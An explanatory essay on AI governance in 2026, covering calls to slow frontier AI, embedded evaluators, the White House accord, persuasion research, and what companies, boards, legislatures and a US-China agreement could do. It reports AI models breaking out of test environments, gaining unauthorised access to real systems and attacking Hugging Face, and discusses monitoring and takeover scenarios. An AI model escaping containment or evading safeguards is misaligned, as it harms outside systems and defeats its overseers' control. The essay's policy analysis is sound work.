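Another argument is that companies don't need the government's help to slow down. David Sacks, the administration's former head of AI and cryptocurrency policy, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down by themselves. He added that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability is worthwhile anyway, according to *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

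Sacks is right about some designs, because customers will pay for an agent that does what they ask and companies don't need a law to make them build one. But other precautions, such as keeping reasoning readable, can reduce performance or raise costs without giving customers much in return, so companies hesitate to adopt them unless their competitors do too.

The largest companies may also be using safety to protect themselves from competition. This concern is serious because a rule that requires expensive audits is easier for a trillion-dollar company to satisfy than for a new one. Legislators can reduce the problem by applying the strictest requirements only to the most capable models.

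The administration opposes a law that would slow every company, and it dismisses requests to let the companies agree to slow down together. A chief executive who is willing to slow down can therefore only do so alone, which brings the greatest competitive disadvantage. An official who sincerely believes that companies should restrain themselves could make restraint easier, with little political risk, by having the Justice Department respond quickly to a request for a business review letter.

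### What leaders don't know

A president or senator deciding whether to slow AI has to rely largely on the companies that build it for information. Those companies may exaggerate the danger to impress investors or play it down to protect sales. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, because the labs hold the most useful measurements and often don't release them, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

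In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asks what people at the labs might see that others can't. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the insights team at Epoch AI, suggests that a pretraining team might notice unusually large gains in efficiency before they show up in a finished model. He doesn't think insiders currently have a specific finding that would justify much more alarm, but he isn't sure.

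The published signs are inconclusive. Denain was most struck by OpenAI data showing that its researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. At that rate, spending would grow 64-fold in half a year. Research clearly hasn't sped up nearly that much, and part of the growth may reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT, whose use the data left out. Denain reads the growth as evidence that researchers get a lot of value from the agents, but not as strong evidence that AI will soon be improving itself without people.

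Because of this uncertainty, sceptical officials can always find an innocent explanation for the latest warning. It also makes action harder for worried officials, who may have no solid evidence to show Congress, or may slow the industry too early and use up a lead of a few months before the danger arrives.

More independent information would help both. As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Companies would issue a warning in 80% of dangerous cases, but also in 40% of harmless ones, because warnings attract attention. After a warning, the official should put the chance of danger at

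(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

If the same warning came from an outside evaluator who raised false alarms only 10% of the time, the figure would double to 67%.

Embedded evaluators could provide warnings of that kind. Under Amodei's plan, they have offices, access badges and company laptops, and they examine the training process as well as finished models. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But if a company can remove whatever it considers commercially sensitive before anyone else reads the evaluators' report, government officials will still be relying on the company's version of the facts. A law could require evaluators to give an unredacted copy to a government agency with the staff to understand it and the security to keep it from rivals.

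## What has changed leaders' minds

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leading figures at four rival AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. They had heard the main arguments for years. The weeks around that day are the best recent example of AI leaders changing their position, but a single case with no comparison can't show for certain why they did.

### From the summer's incidents to Amodei's essay

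That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In the worst case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Internal warnings seem to have had less effect than the incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives took the danger seriously only after the hacking had happened.

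On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon argued the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities.

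Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure is a personal estimate, but the admission that there is no plan yet is harder to dismiss, because Hubinger is responsible for that work and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was.

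Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned, but the resignation is not one of the two reasons he gives for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

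Amodei also explains why he had rejected earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he writes, nobody could say convincingly what developers would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying. Evidence of danger alone might therefore not have persuaded him, because he also needed to see a use for the delay.

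The essay proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab accepts embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
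3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". This was a surprise because Musk had stayed out of other industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

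None of these replies said how much slower a company would go. Altman went furthest, with his promise to accept embedded evaluators.

Politics may explain part of the agreement. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a law to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

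However, some of the companies' decisions came before this pressure peaked. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. These pauses can't have been responses to Coxon's posts or Amodei's essay. More likely, the incidents changed what the companies did, and the resignation and the approaching election then made it easier for their leaders to call for a slowdown in public.

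### The president's response

President Trump's first reply, the next day, was fairly mild. On a trip to Ireland, he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were describing things that wouldn't happen. He gave no details of possible rules and said that winning the race with China would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

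On 14 September Trump was much harsher. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also reports that he said only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That day, during a live interview, he spoke by phone with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and they agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

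Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, explains why the warnings had so little effect on Trump. Trump saw AI as a race that America was winning, a construction boom and a reason for the rising stock market. He also saw the boom as his own achievement, so calls to slow it sounded to him like an attempt to deny him his place in history. Some of his advisers were already saying that the panic was manufactured. The incidents that worried Amodei did not challenge any of these views.

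Trump extended the argument to other countries' proposals in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI, though he added that the United States would watch the technology closely through the Justice Department. Earlier that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and asked leading countries to share information about new ones.

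### The White House accord

A week later, on 29 September, the president adopted a version of oversight that he could present as his own. He and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses his preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should have when they train and deploy frontier models:

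- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

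The accord covers training as well as release, which improves on rules that apply only to finished products. The instruction about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. But the accord creates no legal duties, and the president called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

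The accord was vague enough that its signers could interpret it very differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. This vagueness probably made the accord possible, since the president would not have signed an explicit speed limit, and Amodei might have refused if the text had promised never to regulate. It also makes the signatures weak evidence of what anyone will do next.

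On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the members answer to the president and his chief of staff, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the group would have or describe any oversight.

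In November the president sounded more open to safeguards. He told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was willing to work on them with Democrats, provided regulation didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters (2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, adds that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

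At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he then opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has him warning against "robust regulations". Opposing only "globalist" regulation could leave room for a strict American law, which opposing "robust regulations" would rule out. But in the longer quotation he also opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so he probably didn't mean to leave much room for such a law.

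Trump said on 13 September that guardrails were possible and called the danger a hoax the next day, so he did not gradually convert from one view to the other. His tone changed several times that autumn, but he kept the condition that America must stay ahead of China throughout.

### Words and decisions

| Leader | Changed words | Related decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Called for slower growth in capabilities | Brought in embedded evaluators, and later postponed pretraining the next model |
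| Altman | Said that pacing would be worth its cost | Promised embedded evaluators and postponed OpenAI's share offering |
| Musk | Endorsed Amodei's essay | Signed the accord |
| Hassabis | Called the essay's direction correct | Google's chief executive signed the accord |
| Trump | Moved from "hoax" to accepting some guardrails | Signed a voluntary accord and set up a task force without stated powers |

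The decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI required some sacrifice, whereas an endorsement on social media requires almost none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or merely positioning the company. A sincere executive would endorse a slowdown 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, so an endorsement raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 60%. If the executive then delays a valuable model, which sincere executives would do 50% of the time and insincere ones 10% of the time, the chance rises to 88%.

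The president's words are an equally poor guide to his government's decisions. In June, three months before he called the danger a hoax, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Trump even said there was no reason to worry because his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "potentially bad" things. He was willing to restrict one company in the name of national security, but not to accept a general rule based on a danger he denied. People who want him to adopt a precaution may not need to convince him that the danger is real.

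### The sceptics' case

Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves. On the night of the endorsements, he wrote that failing to do so would reveal a bid for "regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller competitors.

The election theory now looks weak, because Americans voted on 3 November and Anthropic didn't announce its six-week delay until 30 November, too late to influence the result. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to test, because a company can be afraid of AI and still prefer rules that suit it. That charge also conflicts with Trump's objection, since Sacks suspected that executives wanted regulation because it would help them, while Trump asked why they would want regulation that could ruin them.

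The companies have partly passed Sacks's test, since they held back models and training without waiting for a law. A sceptic could still reasonably wait to see whether a company accepts a delay that makes it lose first place.

Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic, which would have a head start if the government required every lab to copy practices it already had. Karpf would rather see existing agencies enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

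Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would depend on the company's goodwill. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

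The reply to both sceptics is that outsiders can check whether a lab keeps a commitment without having to decide whether Amodei is sincere. He presents embedded evaluators as the way to make promises about pacing verifiable. If a lab says it waits 14 days before using a new model in research, an evaluator with a company laptop can find out whether it did.

METR's work at Anthropic gives both sides some support. METR publicly disputed the company's risk report, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. But Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking most of METR's reasoning, and the company could end the arrangement. Outside checking therefore works for simple promises that are clearly either kept or broken, such as a waiting period, but much less well for judgements that depend on secret data. Karpf's objection about enforcement still stands, because an evaluator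 can report a broken promise but can't impose a penalty.

### Research on persuasion

There is little research on how to persuade decision-makers about AI, and most of it predates the events of 2026. The largest experiment on legislators is Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with a think tank, they sent randomly varied emails about AI policy to 7,355 American state legislators and tracked who engaged with the emails and a webinar invitation. Legislators engaged about as much with emails built around a story as with emails offering expert information. Presenting AI as an ethical rather than an economic issue also made little difference.

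Legislators' attention is a necessary first step, but the experiment didn't measure how anyone voted. The emails also didn't ask legislators to accept a drawback such as slower growth, and people probably resist that more than they resist a webinar.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the British campaign group ControlAI, describes the group's meetings with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This shows that a small organisation can win public support from politicians in about a year, although signing a statement commits them to very little. It is unclear how many of them the briefings persuaded, because there was no comparison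 group and politicians who accept such a meeting may already be sympathetic.

Who makes the argument seems to matter to technical audiences. Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers for their opinions of eight introductory readings in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. The sample was small, and researchers who like an article may not change their work because of it.

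Argument alone does little to change experts' minds. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues had 169 people debate and forecast threats to humanity over several months, with rewards for persuasive arguments. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The two groups were still far apart at the end. The typical AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%.

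A follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe this century was still about 20% and the sceptics' about 0.1%. The groups had more success identifying evidence that would change their minds. One of the most important questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Incidents like those of 2026 are much closer to that kind of evidence than another essay.

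Scenarios and war games let people experience a decision without waiting for a disaster. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*, but this did not lead the administration to support a slowdown. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and companies developing advanced AI. It reports that races between the teams tended to end badly and that cooperation was important to a good outcome. These observations come from people who helped design and run the game, and its rules partly determine what players learn. Nobody compared the participants' later decisions with those of similar people who hadn't played.

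### Practical lessons

Advisers help most by preparing a safer option before leaders want one. Altman could accept embedded evaluators within days because Amodei had already described what they would do, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission. A common speed limit depended on rivals and governments, and nobody had worked one out in the same detail. By the end of September the companies had signed an accord that included outside evaluation but no limit on speed. A research team that wants its company to keep a model's reasoning readable should have a working version and an estimate of its cost ready, so that leaders can choose it after an incident.

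The best time to ask leaders to choose safer designs is after an incident, although incidents don't persuade everyone. Amodei and Trump knew about the same attack and drew opposite conclusions. An incident is more persuasive to people who have agreed beforehand on what it would prove. A board could decide, before anything goes wrong, which results would make it hold a model back. Those results would then be harder to explain away. The midterm elections probably helped persuade legislators, who could win votes by acting, but they also made it easier for Sacks to dismiss the warnings as campaigning.

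The right messenger depends on the leader. The public found Coxon credible partly because he was giving up his job, and Hubinger partly because his admission embarrassed his own employer. Neither was likely to persuade Trump, who saw experts as opponents, and Amodei was even less likely to because his company had disputes with the administration. Trump was more willing to listen to Huang, who said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". He would probably take a specific precaution more seriously if Huang or a national security official proposed it than if Anthropic did, though nobody has tested this.

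Advisers should also answer the leader's actual objection, which for Trump is China. Amodei has a suitable argument, quoted by ABC News, that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. A president could accept that and still think talk of extinction is a hoax. A chief executive who already fears extinction needs a different argument, such as evidence that a readable model would add a delay of six weeks rather than six months.

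## How much a willing leader can do

Leaders who want safer AI designs have only the powers of their own office, and most of those powers lose their effect when a rival catches up or a successor changes course. Estimates of what these leaders could still achieve usually start from political will, meaning how many powerful people would give something up for safety.

### Estimates by level of support

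Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher alarmed by Astra's reported loops, described four levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Plan A requires enough support for a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the US government treats a longer lead for American companies as a top security priority. In Plan C, the government does little, but the leading company will use its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, a company's leaders mostly ignore misalignment, and a small group of employees takes whatever safety measures need few resources.

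Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. This July 2026 scenario recommends Plan A and defines the other plans slightly differently. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, estimated how each plan would turn out if people attempted it from early 2029. The figures below come from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). "Time" is the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that could take over. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the six writers.

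| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D: race | Almost nobody | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: spend the lead | The leading company | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | The US government | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | The US government | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
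| A: verified slowdown | The US and Chinese governments | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |

By these estimates, a willing company acting alone achieves about a third of the best plan's improvement over a race (15 of 47 percentage points). Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other plans in the table. The estimates also assume that a race would be very dangerous. If a race had a 90% chance of avoiding a takeover, no plan could add more than 10 points.

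Plan C lengthens the dangerous period by only about five weeks compared with Plan D but improves the odds by 15 points, so delay can't easily explain the difference between them. Plan C+ adds almost five more months and improves the odds by only 5 more points. If the estimates are roughly right, most of what a willing company achieves comes from how it uses its people and chips and which designs it chooses, and much less from waiting.

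Going by the figures in the table, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A does about as much good as moving three points from Plan D to Plan C. A chief executive with any real influence on governments might therefore achieve more by working through them than by working inside the company.

### A safety team

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a rushed company where ten employees worry about misalignment and everyone else pays it lip service. The ten can gather evidence of danger, put safeguards in place and do alignment research. They have little political capital, so leaving them alone must be easier for the company than firing them. Their safeguards must use few resources, perhaps 3% of the company's compute, and barely disrupt anyone else's work, or colleagues will remove the safeguards.

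In the replies, the safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the team could do almost nothing useful without disrupting other people's work, though he grants that it could probably check records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. He also thinks ten typical safety researchers would get closer to 0.3% of the compute, because leaders would expect less from their work than from anyone else's.

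OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it checks. At that rate, a team with 3% of the company's compute could monitor activity that uses 15% of it, and a team with 0.3% could monitor activity that uses 1.5%. Either team would have to choose which agents to check, and those working on the next model would be a sensible choice.

The team can lose its influence without anyone deciding to take it away. Other commenters point out that a company may restrict information so tightly that the team can't find out what is happening on the riskiest projects. It may also stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important work to a small trusted group once AI can replace most of the staff.

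Outsiders can help by developing safeguards simple enough for such a team to install. Shlegeris suggests that if the leading company is irresponsible, a more careful competitor should perhaps prioritize research the leader can use over reducing the risk from its own models.

A worried employee can also resign, though Shlegeris usually advises against this at companies with very few safety staff. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more public attention than most internal memos could. But an employee can resign only once, and afterwards can't install or repair anything at the company. Resigning makes more sense for someone who has little influence there, or whose safety work many colleagues could do.

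### A chief executive

A chief executive can change a company's schedule, staffing and designs without asking anyone outside it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gives more detail on Anthropic's November measures. Employees may still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait. The technical staff Anthropic had already reassigned came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), three of the teams that do most to advance capability. Constantin reports that the company will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

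OpenAI's leaders used similar powers in September to delay training their most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

A chief executive can also cancel such measures alone. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Even a chief executive who stays committed can delay for only a few months before a competitor takes the lead. A safer design can still be useful after that, because a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable can read it even when a competitor is ahead.

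Rivals may also copy what the company does. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it creates a dilemma, because a leading company has more influence on the others, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Lotz reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their reply is weaker evidence of a race to the top than a matching delay would have been.

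#### What embedded evaluators add

Embedded evaluators can check a chief executive's promises only as well as their access allows. Lifland and colleagues describe several levels of access, from public information, through answers to a fixed list of questions, to the systems an ordinary employee can use. METR has had roughly employee-level access at Anthropic, whereas an evaluator limited to a questionnaire has to trust the company's answers.

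The arrangement is voluntary, so a fixed-term contract would help, particularly if the evaluator could tell the public that the company had cancelled it. Lifland and colleagues think embedded auditors would be enough for governments to enforce domestic rules, as long as officials can punish violations.

### A board

Directors can overrule or replace a chief executive, but they depend on the same employees and investors as the executive does. Formal authority was not enough for OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had said he was not consistently candid with them but gave few details. A board that held back one dangerous model and published its reasons might keep more support.

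A board can use its power most easily before a crisis, for example by adopting a rule like OpenAI's that lets an alignment evaluation block a model's internal use. Managers would then have to ask the board for an exception. The White House accord's independent board committees could give directors the information they need, though the accord can't make them act on it.

### A head of government

A president can slow every American lab at once, so none of them falls behind another by slowing down. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require such a slowdown today with almost no preparation, although some of their proposals may need Congress. They suggest starting with simple rules and replacing them as officials gain experience.

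The simplest rule is a pause that requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves none for training. A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for work on capabilities. Regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

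A different rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while research moves slowly and a large effect if it speeds up. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly therefore have less reason to object.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would keep it below a set level, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. In their illustration, a race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit reduces this to about 40%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach that total in about 17 months, since

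1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 0.40.

This is an extraordinarily high risk for a government to permit. By comparison, US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

A limit on risk encourages safer designs more than a limit on speed does. A company that kept its model's reasoning readable could continue work that would put a company with a less readable model over the limit. But a risk limit depends on assessors' judgement, so companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and officials could use the assessments to punish a company they disliked. A rule that every company must use 70% of its compute for customers is harder to abuse.

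#### How long it lasts

Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. The earlier formula gives the same result if the lead is six months and half of China's progress is home-grown. A president could let the labs speed up again before China caught up, so a domestic slowdown gains at most about a year unless China slows down too.

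#### The export controls of June 2026

A government can act quickly when no legislature has to vote. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic three days after the general release of Claude Fable 5.

But the order is weak evidence that a president could set the pace of AI. It left Anthropic free to train its next model, and officials didn't have to measure how the company used its compute or decide which research was safe. It also applied to only one company, which supports the worry that officials would single out companies they dislike.

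### A legislature

A law can outlast the chief executive or president who wanted it, and it can require cooperation that companies now offer voluntarily. Lifland and colleagues think, for example, that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may take an act of Congress.

Amodei's requests to Congress grew considerably during 2026. In June he asked for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also have made developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

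According to Parekh, the five November principles go further. They would let government testers or licensed outsiders stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. The law would block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Congress would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Like Anthropic's own rule, a legal wait would cap the number of model generations a company can build in a year.

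| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |
| 9 months (Lifland and colleagues' proposal) | 1.3 |

The legal wait would therefore be a much stronger restraint than Anthropic's own rule if AI research became very fast. Amodei can more easily ask for a legal wait because it would hold back his competitors too.

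Whether such a law restrains anyone depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If, hypothetically, five labs each released six models a year and CAISI could finish only 20 evaluations on time, a third of the models could be released without a finished evaluation. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

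Politics will probably limit what Congress can do. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, but that the White House may resist. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the new majority would need many votes from the president's own party to impose a speed limit on AI development over the president's objection. It can still hold hearings and bargain over bills the president needs.

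State legislatures can act before the federal government does. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's June proposal would have let federal law override state law on the specific safety functions it covered. The newer position makes it less likely that a weak federal law would override a stronger one in California or New York.

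### Two rival governments

Lifland and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China could last for years or even decades, because neither side would be using up a lead over the other. *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail. In the scenario, an American president proposes it in 2029, and China accepts because it fears the same dangers and is losing the race.

At first the rules are crude. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's sites, and all new training stops. In 2030 research resumes under four principles. It must go slowly enough for people to be confident it is safe, and nearly all of it must be public. Many companies and countries should be able to catch up with the frontier, and the governments should be able to undo the progress if the agreement fails.

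Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both governments then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. People keep these AIs in secure data centres, monitor their written reasoning, and use them to work on alignment. Developers no longer gain from racing, so they have no reason to give up readable reasoning. Development of superintelligence resumes in 2040.

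#### Checking without trust

The governments can check on each other because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few factories make them. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Equipment to check how it is used would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

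The world would keep building chips during a long agreement, so if it collapsed after several years, the race would resume with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. The scenario addresses this danger by putting each country's new data centres where its rival could seize or threaten them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Either side would then lose much of its new compute by breaking the agreement. The idea is ingenious, but both governments would have to spend enormous sums on data centres they expect to lose in a crisis.

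#### Why not go slower?

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not stretching the process over 50 years:

- Agreements break down. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.
- A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could eventually build a dangerous AI with them, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade.
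- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a small laboratory might one day train what now requires a vast data centre. Inspectors could not find every small laboratory.
- AI might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and those risks accumulate during the wait.

Together these reasons suggest a limit of one or two decades, much longer than the six weeks a company can manage alone or the one year a country can. If alignment were still unsolved by then, Plan A would let the pause continue past that limit.

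#### The odds

Rodriguez and Cox give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, compared with Hamamoto's 3–15%. Their estimate may be higher because it includes similar plans. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, and calls the plan "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse. Lifland is more pessimistic. He gives a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, which implies a 28% chance of one.

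The people who know Plan A best therefore expect it not to happen. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. This is reasonable for a research group, but a leader also needs a plan for the likelier case in which the other side refuses.

### Is an agreement possible?

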